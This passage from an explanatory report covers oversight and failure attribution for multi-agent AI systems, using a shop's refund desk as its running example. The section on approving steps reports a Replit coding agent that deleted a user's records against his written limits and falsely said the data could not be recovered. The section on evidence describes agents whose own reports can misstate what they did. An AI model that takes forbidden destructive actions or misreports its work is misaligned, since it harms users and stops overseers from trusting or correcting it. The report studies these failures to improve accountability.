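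The label made little difference overall. But among managers whose companies already treated AI agents as employees, scrutiny was 16% lower for the "AI employee" than for the AI tool. (SUCCESS describes the measure as monitoring intensity, while PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* describes it as error detection.) In the same group, the label reduced the manager's share of accountability by about 9 percentage points and raised the AI system's share by about 8, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI*. These effects need to be replicated, because they appeared in one group and not in the sample as a whole.

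The experiment also shows why an approver needs a real alternative to approval. In the control group, 98% of managers asked for an additional review when it was free, but only 45% did when it had a cost. If the shop deducts points from approvers who send claims back for a second look, they will probably send back fewer.

Neither experiment reproduces a normal working day. A third of the programming tasks contained a silent error, so an approver who sees one bad refund among 100 good ones may well become less alert than these participants were. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the research on oversight for relying largely on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, or on theory alone.

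*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to supervise the work as it happens. For the coat, this would mean asking a person to read the creased receipt when the intake agent is unsure of the month, instead of asking them later to approve a summary that omits the doubt.

### Approving each step without authorising the result

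An approver can check every request correctly and still be unable to prevent a harmful result. Huang distinguishes approving an agent's individual operations, such as a command, from authorising the outcome they produce. Huang writes that a log might contain 47 approvals and no indication of the outcome they produced.

In Huang's main example, an investor named Lemkin used a coding agent from the company Replit to build software on top of a database of contacts. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and created 4,000 fake user records. It also falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the deleted data. Huang, drawing on reporting by *Fortune*, writes that each step was plausible on its own and none triggered a hard stop.

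The steps were "permitted" only in the sense that the agent's permissions allowed them. Lemkin had authorised a task, but nobody had authorised the deletion, and he had written his limits in capital letters. It would be hard to hold him responsible merely because he was supervising the agent at the time.

A shop can lose money on refunds even when nobody breaks a rule. Suppose a customer buys a $600 coat every week, wears it to an event and returns it within 30 days. Each claim reaches the approver separately and meets the shop's policy, so the approver is right to accept it. After a year the shop has refunded $31,200 for 52 worn coats, and the approver has never had a chance to consider the pattern.

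To make someone responsible for the pattern, the shop has to show them the customer's history and tell them to watch it. It could also set a limit on the outcome, such as three refunds per customer every three months, and have the payment software block the fourth until a person has reviewed all four. A written instruction to the agent would be weaker, because the agent can lose it. The Meta researcher told her agent to suggest what to delete and wait for her answer, but its memory system dropped that instruction.

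### What Singapore and the EU expect of organisations

Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives detailed guidance on making human supervision effective in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, updated 5 June 2026). The framework starts from the position that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

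IMDA recommends dividing this responsibility before deployment. Senior leaders decide what the agents may be used for and set the limits. Product teams design, test and monitor them, security teams protect them, and users follow the policies and report faults. In one of IMDA's examples, the accounting firm PwC uses three agents to draft parts of internal reports. The owner of the application must ensure suitable human oversight, and employees must check any draft they use. At the refund desk, the customer service manager would be the owner and so would be responsible for a badly designed summary.

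Ronanki (2025), in *Facilitating Trustworthy Human-Agent Collaboration in LLM-based Multi-Agent System oriented Software Engineering*, proposes a stricter rule for software teams. No agent may do a task unless a named human is accountable for delegating it and validating the result. The rule gives every task a human owner, but it doesn't ensure that the owner has the time or evidence to validate the result. Ronanki has not yet tested the proposal.

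IMDA also wants people to approve important steps before agents take them. Its examples are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments, unusual behaviour and anything above a limit the user has set. If the shop followed this list literally, a person would have to approve every $20 refund, and the queue would grow much longer. But IMDA accepts that people can't supervise everything at scale, and it mentions requiring approval for payments above a set amount as one option. The $500 limit fits that approach, provided the shop checks a sample of smaller refunds.

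Much of the guidance deals with automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has performed well. IMDA suggests several measures against automatic approval:

- Record how often each approver rejects or changes an agent's action, since a very low rate may mean that the approver is agreeing to everything.
- Record how long approvers take, since very fast answers may mean that they are tired or not really checking.
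- Look for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.
- Require a written reason for approving or rejecting a high-risk action.
- Train approvers to recognise common failures, and choose people who know the subject.
- Block the action if no approver is available.

The rejection rate is hard to interpret on its own. If 2% of refund claims are bad, a perfect approver rejects 2% of them, and so does one who rejects every fiftieth claim without reading it. The shop could tell them apart by inserting a few claims it knows are bad and counting how many each approver catches.

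IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short and clear and stating the risk, instead of sending long logs. This is sensible for a supervisor with many requests to review, but a short, clear summary can still be wrong, as the one for the $640 coat was. An approval request, like a handoff between agents, needs to include the link to the receipt and the warning about the crease.

IMDA's framework is guidance, but the European Union has put human oversight into law. As Farrag and Saber summarise the AI Act, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Article 26(2) requires organisations that deploy these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. An organisation therefore can't meet this duty by giving an untrained person an approval button. Huang objects that Article 14 doesn't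 specify whether the overseer must watch single operations or their combined outcome.

Neither duty applies yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The shop's refund desk probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but a similar team of agents that screened job applicants would.

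### Whom managers would blame

Many companies seem not to have settled the question in advance. In 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders, from managers to owners, about who should answer when an AI agent makes a serious mistake. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* gives approximate results:

| Who should answer | Share of respondents |
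|---|---|
| The employee using the agent | about a quarter |
| That employee's manager | about a quarter |
| The company's risk team | about a quarter |
| The AI vendor | about 10% |
| Not sure | about 10% |

Part of this disagreement may be reasonable, because the right answer depends on the mistake. *Entrepreneur* repeats a story from an executive at a company that sells employee-monitoring software. An employee of a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails, and an error in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. The employee is an obvious person to blame if they wrote the instructions and could have tested them. If a manager told them to skip the tests, or the company let an untested system email every customer, the manager or the risk team deserves more of the blame.

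The same survey suggests that the refund approver's job is already common. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese newspaper article that draws on Bloomberg, 48% of the managers let AI do work but require a person to approve the work before it takes effect. Another 35% use AI only for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act on its own with monitoring or spot checks. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, said that when he asked senior executives who would be responsible for an agent's mistake, they most often answered that they had never thought about it.

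## Finding the responsible agent from a log

To find out why the shop refunded a coat, an investigator can read the log, which lists what each agent wrote and which tools it called. Some logs have more than a hundred steps, so researchers have tried using language models to read them. In *automated failure attribution*, a model receives the log of a failed run and names the one agent and one step responsible for the *decisive error*, whereas the replay methods described earlier divide the blame into shares. Researchers define the decisive error in two ways, and the choice can change which agent gets the blame.

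### Two definitions of the decisive error

The more common definition is based on correction. As Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) put it in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a step is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the rest of the run followed from the correction. Several steps can meet this test, so the definition picks the earliest:

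decisive step = min { *i* : correcting step *i* turns the failure into a success }.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point of no return:

decisive step = min { *t* : every feasible continuation after step *t* fails }.

They add that a mistake is still recoverable while a later agent has the job of catching it. In their example, one agent invents a fact and, two steps later, a verifier fails to notice it, so the decisive error is the verifier's.

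The two definitions give different answers for the coat refund. A short log might look like this:

| Step | Agent | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Assigns the claim and attaches the receipt |
| 2 | Intake | Records a $240 coat bought on 12 May |
| 3 | Policy | Counts eight days and approves, without opening the receipt |
| 4 | Payment | Sends $240 |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Tells the customer that the money is on its way |

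Correcting either step 2 or step 3 would have stopped the refund. Step 2 comes first, so the intake agent made the decisive error under the first definition. The policy agent could still have opened the receipt after step 2, so the refund became inevitable only at step 3. The policy agent therefore made the decisive error under the second definition. Without access to the receipt, the policy agent could not have caught the mistake, and step 2 would be the decisive error under both definitions.

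This is much the same as the disagreement between the first-error rule and the last-chance rule for pipelines. Like the last-chance rule, the second definition depends on written duties. Taken literally, its formula would clear the policy agent too, because the payment agent might conceivably have refused to pay at step 4. The policy agent isn't cleared only because the definition adds a condition about whose job it was to catch the mistake, and the payment agent had no duty to check dates.

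The first definition is also hard to apply. The orchestrator could have prevented the refund at step 1 by asking for the sales record, so someone has to decide whether not asking was an error or just a missed opportunity.

### The first benchmark and later scores

Who&When, released in May 2025, was the first widely used test of automated failure attribution. It contains 184 failed logs from 127 systems. Magentic-One, a team with an orchestrator and fixed specialists, produced 58 of the logs, and the other 126 come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for particular tasks. The Magentic-One logs are generally much longer. Human experts read each log and agreed on the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for the failure. They used the definition based on correction, but they judged the effect of a correction from the log instead of rerunning the agents.

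The researchers who built the benchmark tried three ways of using a language model:

- The model reads the whole log and gives one answer.
- The model reads one step at a time, decides whether the step contains the decisive error, and stops at the first yes.
- The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then halves that part again, until one step is left.

Each method has a weakness. A model that reads the whole log can lose track of details. One that goes step by step judges each action before seeing its consequences, and one that halves the log can't recover if it first picks the wrong half. Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent, with a score of 53.5%. Going step by step worked best for finding the step, but scored only 14.2%.

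By late 2026, scores were considerably higher. Liao and colleagues developed EMFA, a method that finds the step where the failure became visible and traces backwards through the information that led to it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat an unsuccessful action. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model then judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. EMFA had the highest step accuracy of the 11 methods in their comparison. Without the search for loops, its step accuracy on the shorter logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

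The newest models do about as well without a special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked several of them to find the error. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the first three rows from Liao and colleagues and the last three from Zheng and colleagues:

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
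|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once, GPT-4o | 59.5 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Simple prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Simple prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Simple prompt, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it found the step in the short logs less often than random guessing would. EMFA more than tripled GPT-4o's accuracy. Opus 5 matched that result with a simple prompt, so a team that already uses a recent model may gain little from EMFA's extra stages. EMFA worked less well with three newer open-weight models than with GPT-4o, perhaps because its prompts are better suited to GPT-4o.

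The last three rows are less certain than the others. They are based on only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so one long log changes the score on long logs by 3.6 points. The benchmark has also been public since May 2025, so newer models may have seen the answers during training.

Over all 184 logs, EMFA found the right agent about 69% of the time and the right step about 45% of the time. That could save an engineer a lot of reading, because a wrong suggestion wastes only a few minutes. But it would be a poor way to decide which supplier pays, because if it did equally well on refund claims, it would pick the wrong agent in about 31 of every 100 disputes.

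### Full and partial logs

The Who&When logs record what the agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the logs leave out too much for a developer to attribute the failure reliably. In the coat refund, for example, an outputs-only log would contain the policy agent's words "eight days, within the limit, approved". But it would not show whether the agent had received the photograph of the receipt, so an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent had skipped the check or had been unable to do it.

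To measure the effect of this missing information, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TraceElephant. They placed a program between the agents and their language models to record every request and response. The benchmark contains 220 failed runs from three systems: Magentic-One, Captain-Agent and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single programming agent whose separate functions count as components. Each record includes the agents' inputs, instructions and tools, and a description of the system.

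Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o tools for looking through these records and then removed parts of them:

| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the system description and settings | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 76%" is the relative increase in step accuracy from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. Agent accuracy rose by 12 points, a relative increase of 22%. The relative gain was larger for steps, probably because a model can often predict which agent was at fault from the agents' roles. Even with the full record, GPT-4o picked the wrong step in seven out of ten cases.

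These tests gave the model either the correct answer to the original task or the results of software tests. Without that help, agent accuracy on the full records fell from 65.9% to 59.1% and step accuracy from 30.3% to 26.1%. At the refund desk, an investigator who knows that the customer bought the coat in March has a much easier job than one who knows only that something seems wrong.

Chen and colleagues also had the model test its guesses by rerunning the agents. It chose up to three steps that might contain the mistake, changed the input at each one to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checked the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% but barely changed agent accuracy. A three-step replay can show that the agents' behaviour improved for a while, but not that the run would have succeeded, so it doesn't fully test either definition of the decisive error.

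Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. When the decisive step was in the first third of the run, the model found it in 8% of cases, compared with 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble for a long time, whereas a late mistake often leaves an error message or a contradiction nearby. If the same pattern holds at the refund desk, an automated investigator would be more likely to miss an orchestrator's poor instructions than a payment agent's failed transfer.

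### A small model trained to find faults

Another option is to train a small model for this one job, as Jiang, Ran and colleagues did in *ASCon* (2026). Their model, also called ASCon, has fewer than 10 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), in addition to a text encoder with about 600 million. It works in five stages:

1. The encoder converts the user's request and each step of the log into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
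2. ASCon adjusts the numbers for each step using the steps just before and after it. It treats the two directions separately, because earlier steps help show whether an action was reasonable and later ones show what it led to.
3. It builds a profile of each agent from the agent's role, its own steps and the log as a whole, giving more weight to the most informative steps. It then adjusts the profile using the agents that acted just before and after.
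4. It combines each agent's profile with that agent's steps, so the same action can look normal for one role and suspicious for another.
5. Two small classifiers estimate the probability that each agent and each step is at fault, and ASCon picks the most likely agent and the most likely step.

ASCon makes the two choices in the last stage separately, so they may not match. At the refund desk, it could pick the policy agent but the intake agent's misreading. Such a mismatch might be a useful sign that two agents were at fault, but the scoring counts at least one of the choices as wrong.

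Jiang and colleagues trained ASCon on 3,208 logs from a collection called TracerTraj and tested it on another 790. They then tried it on Who&When without further training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Agent, TracerTraj | Step, TracerTraj | Agent, Who&When | Step, Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 54.3 | 32.7 | 58.7 | 22.3 |
| StepFinder, an earlier trained model | 75.2 | 52.7 | 42.9 | 19.0 |
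| ASCon alone | 81.0 | 63.3 | 45.7 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's estimates | – | – | 67.4 | 43.5 |

ASCon did far better than a large general model on logs like those ASCon was trained on. Its step accuracy fell by two-thirds on unfamiliar logs, where it was worse than DeepSeek-V4-Pro at finding both the agent and the step. But adding ASCon's estimates to DeepSeek's prompt nearly doubled DeepSeek's step accuracy, so the estimates contained useful information that DeepSeek had missed. With them, DeepSeek's scores were close to EMFA's overall scores of 69% and 45%.

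The fall in accuracy may be related to how researchers make training logs. *AgenTracer*, the paper that introduced TracerTraj, creates labels by replaying runs with changes and by planting errors. *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark with 12,326 failed runs, replays part of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs in which the planted error turned success into failure. The advantage of planting errors this way is that researchers know the original run succeeded without the error and don't have to rely on an expert's opinion.

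However, planting errors can leave accidental clues. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that uses only the words in one step at a time, so it can't detect, for example, that a date contradicts one in an earlier step. Yet it found the planted error in all 311 Who&When Pro runs from an agent that plays text games, while GPT-4.1, which was given the whole log, found it in 58.8%.

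In 310 of those runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error, because of how the software resumed the run. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these logs scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while untrained models' scores fell by at most nine.

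Xu and Gao did not examine TracerTraj, so they don't show that ASCon learned such clues. Some of ASCon's drop in accuracy must have other causes, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro also found fewer steps on Who&When and was not trained on TracerTraj. Still, a team should test any trained fault-finder on the team's own past failures before trusting a high published score.

### Information that a model's answer leaves out

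Zheng and colleagues tested whether models that give the wrong answer still contain information about the right one. They used open-weight models because they needed access to activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The seven models they studied had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the decisive step from the activations at the end of each step.

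The probe was more accurate than the best of three prompting methods for every model, on both short and long logs. On short logs, the probe found the right step in 36.5% to 47.6% of cases, compared with 11.1% to 23.8% for the best prompting method. On long logs, the probe found it in 17.9% to 28.6% of cases, compared with 3.6% to 17.9%. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

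That name is probably too strong. Unlike the prompted models, the probe was trained on logs with known answers, so it may have learned what decisive errors in Who&When tend to look like rather than detecting a conclusion the model had already reached. A fairer comparison would train a text-only classifier, like the one Xu and Gao used, on the same logs.

A second experiment gives somewhat better evidence. Language models contain many attention heads, components that determine which earlier parts of the text affect the next word. Zheng and colleagues looked for heads that concentrated on the decisive step and other heads that strongly influenced the model's final answer. They took a vote among the first group and fed the winning step into the second, a technique they call grafting. They needed logs with known answers to choose the heads, but not to apply the technique to a new log.

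Grafting found the right step more often than the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and log type. It found the right agent more often in 11 combinations and less often in three. On long logs, the largest model, Qwen 7B, found the right agent 32.1% of the time with grafting and 64.3% with the best prompt. The heads seem to carry useful information that the answer often leaves out, but using it to improve one answer can make another worse.

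Zheng and colleagues also argue that larger models alone won't solve the problem, since accuracy did not rise steadily with size among the small models. Their results for large commercial models make this less convincing. On short logs, those models found the right step in 42.9% to 52.4% of cases with a simple prompt, compared with 7.9% to 22.2% for the small models. They also did better than any small model with grafting. For the shop, using a stronger model would be a simpler improvement than altering a weak one.

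### When more than one agent is at fault

Nearly all these scores depend on the assumption that each log has one correct answer. Human experts often agree on that answer, but not always. Three experts labelled the TraceElephant logs, and their initial agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They later settled every disagreement through discussion.

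Agreement also depends on the kind of work. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in 400 customer service logs and 86 programming logs. On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.91 for the customer service logs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for the programming logs, which averaged 120. At least two annotators chose the same answer in 98.2% of the customer service logs and 91.9% of the programming logs. A refund desk's logs are probably more like the customer service logs, so the higher agreement on those is encouraging.

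Annotators can largely agree on one agent even when more than one was at fault. An annotator who thinks the intake and policy agents share the blame equally still has to choose one step. If they all follow the rule of choosing the earliest decisive error, they will agree on the intake agent, and the label will leave out the policy agent's skipped check.

The assumption that a single agent is responsible fails when several agents make the same mistake. If all three readers write "May" and nobody checks the result of the vote, correcting any one of them leaves the result unchanged, so the log has no decisive error under the definition based on correction. Under the definition based on inevitability, the second reader in the log made the decisive error, because its vote settled the majority.

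But the readers worked at the same time, so their order in the log may depend only on which one finished first. Liao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both use formal definitions that assume exactly one agent acts at each step. That assumption suits a pipeline, but in a parallel system, someone has to impose an order on the agents' actions before either definition applies.

The effect on the score depends on whether the benchmark accepts more than one culprit. With a single label, a method that names the policy agent for the coat refund gets no credit if the label is the intake agent, and full credit if it is the policy agent. A benchmark called Aegis instead asks for the set of faulty agents. One common way to score such sets is F1, which gives partial credit:

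F1 = 2 × correct names / (2 × correct names + wrong names + missed names).

In the refund pipeline, the intake and policy agents were both at fault and the payment agent was not. Four possible answers would get these scores:

| Agents named | Single label, intake agent | F1 | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | right | 0.67 | wrong |
| Policy | wrong | 0.67 | wrong |
| Intake and policy | not allowed | 1.00 | right |
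| Intake, policy and payment | not allowed | 0.80 | wrong |

Blaming every agent scores higher on F1 than naming one guilty agent, even though it accuses an innocent one. Xu and Gao found that this matters in practice on Aegis, where GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 50.0% over all the logs and a rule that always blames every agent had 49.2%. GPT-4.1 was much better at identifying the exact set of guilty agents, which it did in 20.7% of logs, compared with 1.5% for the rule.

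ASCon can also identify several faulty agents. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, its F1 score for identifying the faulty agents on Aegis was 86.5%, about the same as an earlier model trained on the same data. When it also had to match each faulty agent with its type of mistake, the score fell to 31.8%. The type of mistake matters if the shop wants to distinguish a misread date from a skipped check, since the suppliers may have promised different things.

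Other researchers allow for joint fault from the start. *POIROT* (2026) tests a medical system with seven components, including agents, equipment and people, and marks each one as implicated or not, which gives 128 possible answers. Some of the faults involve both an agent and a piece of equipment. *RecordRoute* (2026) reviews a method that returns a range of suspect steps instead of a single one. A range is less precise, but it avoids false certainty when the choice between steps 2 and 3 is close.

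A single decisive error is still worth looking for, because *DCFA* (2026) defends it as the most useful point for repairing the task. An engineer with time for one repair may need only that error, but a shop deciding who should bear the loss on the coat also needs to know about the skipped check.

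## Which records can show who was responsible

The shop's records determine whether anyone can find the skipped check on the coat claim, and a log of what the agents said is not enough. Better evidence usually comes from outside the agent under investigation. When several companies supply the agents, each company also needs a reason to trust the others' records.

### Evidence for one wrong refund

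To work out who was responsible for the $240, the shop has to answer five questions. For each one, some records are much stronger than the agent's own account:

| Question | Stronger record | Agent's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the refund? | The manager's dated permission, with its limits | "I am allowed to approve refunds" |
| Which agent acted? | An identifier for that particular agent and its model version | "Policy agent" |
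| What did it receive? | The exact form, instructions and attachments | Its summary of the claim |
| What did it do? | The file store's log and the payment provider's log | "Date compared with receipt" |
| What did it pass on? | The message as the next agent received it | "Sent all relevant details" |

An agent's account is weak evidence of what happened, though it is good evidence of what the agent reported, and a false report can itself be a fault. The policy agent can write "Date compared with receipt" without opening any file, but the file store's log has an entry only if a program requested the photograph. That entry shows that the agent received the file, but not that it read the month.

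A document can be both raw evidence and an account. The intake form is the intake agent's account of the receipt, and it is also raw evidence of the information the policy agent had.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) assumes that nobody should trust the agent. It proposes that the service carrying out a request record the request as it arrived, and that the records be stored separately from the agent. At the refund desk, the payment provider would record the $240 transfer, whatever the payment agent wrote about it.

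### When the agents' reports name a suspect

Investigators will often have only the agents' reports, especially if the agents belong to different companies. Arslan tested how much these reports can mislead, using the six-step supply chain from the experiment on shared duties. Each agent that raised an alarm filed a report with the type of problem, a description of the evidence and the step it suspected. A separate language model, the auditor, then had to name the step where the defect entered.

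The main auditor was Qwen3-30B, a mid-range model that played no part in the chains. It read either the agents' reports or the raw documentation from the same runs. Arslan also gave it the reports with a single phrase deleted, the one that named the suspected step. The table shows how often it found the true step, in per cent:

| Model in the chain | Did any agent name the true step? | Full reports | Reports without suspects | Raw documents |
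|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | no | 4.1 | 45.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | yes | 70.5 | 55.7 | 76.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 8.7 | 35.4 | 69.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | yes | 80.6 | 71.6 | 69.1 |

In 95% of runs with the full reports, the auditor named a step that some agent had already proposed. This was a serious problem for the GPT-4.1 mini chains, because no agent had proposed the true step in 5,875 of the 9,878 runs that Arslan sorted this way. The auditor was right in 4.1% of those 5,875 runs. It would have been right in 20% by guessing among the five possible steps, and in 31% by always blaming the fifth.

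The agents' suspicions were often nearly useless. When a required record was missing, GPT-4.1 mini blamed the first step in 95% of cases, regardless of where the gap was. Claude Haiku's suspicions were much better. When a Claude Haiku agent had correctly named the step with the gap, the auditor did better with the reports than with the raw documents.

Deleting the phrase that named the suspected step improved the auditor's results by 26.7 percentage points. The rest of the report was unchanged, so the phrase caused much of the failure, but not all of it, since the auditor still did better with the raw documents. Some of Claude Haiku's reports also named the true step or company in their free text, and excluding those runs reduced the gain to 20.1 points.

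Arslan had planned the comparison of reports with raw documents in advance, as a descriptive one, but thought of the deletion test later. Repeating the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as auditor gave gains of 38.3 and 25.9 points for the two kinds of chain. Arslan then fixed a plan before trying two stronger auditors and a second setting, a chain of software vendors that build, test and release a program. These are the results for runs in which no agent had named the true step, in per cent:

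| Test | Model in the chain | Full reports | Reports without suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 mini | 5.0 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 mini | 13.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0 | 76.5 |
| Software vendors | GPT-4.1 mini | 6.8 | 54.5 |
| Software vendors | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.5 | 72.6 |

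Deleting a wrong suspicion helped every time, but the loss from deleting a correct one varied much more. With the two stronger auditors, the loss was 30.0 and 17.5 points on the GPT-4.1 mini chains, but only 4.5 and 1.5 points on the Claude Haiku chains, which could be chance. There was no clear loss in the software setting.

Whether to remove the field therefore depends on how often the agents are right. Arslan gives the net change in accuracy as

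Δ = P(wrong) × Δ(wrong) + P(correct) × Δ(correct),

where P(wrong) is the share of cases in which no agent names the true step, and the two Δ terms on the right are the changes that removal causes in each kind of case. For the main auditor and the GPT-4.1 mini chains, those changes are +41.2 and −14.7 points. Suppose the agents name the true step half the time:

0.5 × 41.2 + 0.5 × (−14.7) = +13.25 points.

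Removing the field helps. If they name it 90% of the time, the sum is

0.1 × 41.2 + 0.9 × (−14.7) = −9.11 points,

and the shop should keep the field. The break-even point is 14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7), or about 26%, so removal pays only if the agents miss the true step in more than about a quarter of cases. In the software setting, where removal cost so little, it would pay even with very reliable agents.

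The shop could estimate its agents' reliability from old claims whose causes it already knows. Arslan also suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that the shop can hide the conclusions from an auditor but show them to staff who find them useful. For the coat claim, the auditor would see "photograph not opened" but not "policy agent probably at fault".

The runs without a planted defect show a different danger, which is that the auditor may repeat a false alarm. When the prompt allowed that nothing might be wrong, the auditor accused nobody in 7,996 such runs where every agent had stayed silent. But if an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of runs with GPT-4.1 mini and 62.6% with Claude Haiku. Arslan concludes that the auditor mostly relays accusations and almost never originates them. The claim that it almost never originates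 them is less certain, because accusing nobody was the right answer in those 7,996 runs.

When an earlier version of the prompt told the auditor that a defect existed, the auditor agreed in 62.3% and 83.3% of the silent, defect-free runs. A shop that uses an auditor should therefore ask whether a refund was wrong before asking which agent caused the error.

### Tying an agent to a person

Logs from several companies are of little use if nobody can tell whose agent made a request. Reece (2026) points out in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing permission systems assume a single organisation's network and only a few handovers. A refund desk whose vendor hires another company's receipt reader already fits both assumptions poorly.

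South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a credential made of three tokens, which are small digital documents that a program can present to a service:

- An identity token for the person.
- An identity token for the agent, which can also list its abilities and limits.
- A delegation token, signed by the person, that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to check whether the person has cancelled it.

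The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "log in with" buttons and calendar permissions. A service would check the tokens before acting, so the payment provider could confirm that the customer service manager had authorised this agent.

The limits are harder to write than to sign. South and colleagues think instructions in ordinary language are too ambiguous to rely on alone. They suggest that a language model translate them into exact rules about files, tools and accounts, and that the person then check the rules. For example, "Handle ordinary refunds" might become "read receipts and orders, and pay at most $500 to the original card". The $240 coat refund satisfies that rule, so a credential can show that the desk had permission to send the money, but not whether the customer deserved it.

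*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) separates owning an agent from giving it permission. In its scheme, an action is authorised only if the person owns the agent, has given it that permission and has not revoked it, and the time falls within the agreed period. Two agents started from the same release have the same model fingerprint, so each needs its own cryptographic key. Without separate keys, the shop couldn't prove which of its three identical readers wrote "May".

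A vendor could also change the model behind an agent and keep the old key. Ramil and colleagues would look for changes in behaviour, such as slower answers or more refusals, but they acknowledge that this method would miss a replacement whose behaviour stays within the set tolerances.

Each further handover needs its own record, and the permissions should get narrower along the way. On the coat claim they might look like this:

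| From | To | Permission | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Orchestrator | Handle refund claims | $500 each, until 30 June |
| Orchestrator | Vendor's policy agent | Read and decide the coat claim | One hour |
| Orchestrator | Payment agent | Refund the coat | $240, once |

According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cryptography can prevent a later agent from widening the permission it received. But a model may choose how much permission to pass on, so an orchestrator could still give the payment agent the full $500.

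Limits on each payment don't control the total either. Twenty payment agents with a $500 limit each could send $10,000 between them. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves each amount against both an individual and a total limit before it issues a single-use credential. The paper also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, so a mandate for $240 would not authorize a payment of $420.

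### Two proposals for a shared trail

Permissions show what each agent was allowed to do. An investigator following a claim from one company to another also needs records of what happened, in a form that all the companies can read. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent, the booking agency's agent or the airline's agent could be at fault, and without linked records the user can't tell which.

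*Agent Accountability Conformance* (Mih, 2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Internet-Drafts are proposals with no standing as standards, and they expire after six months at most. This one, dated 7 September 2026, describes its sample field names as placeholders. Mih invites comments at whatever venue the IETF charters for the subject, which suggests that no official group had taken it on by then.

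Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four kinds of record:

| Record | Example from the coat refund |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The customer's request on 20 May |
| Delegation | The orchestrator assigns the claim to the policy agent |
| Action | The payment provider receives a request for $240 |
| Authorisation transition | The manager's permission to pay up to $500 takes effect |

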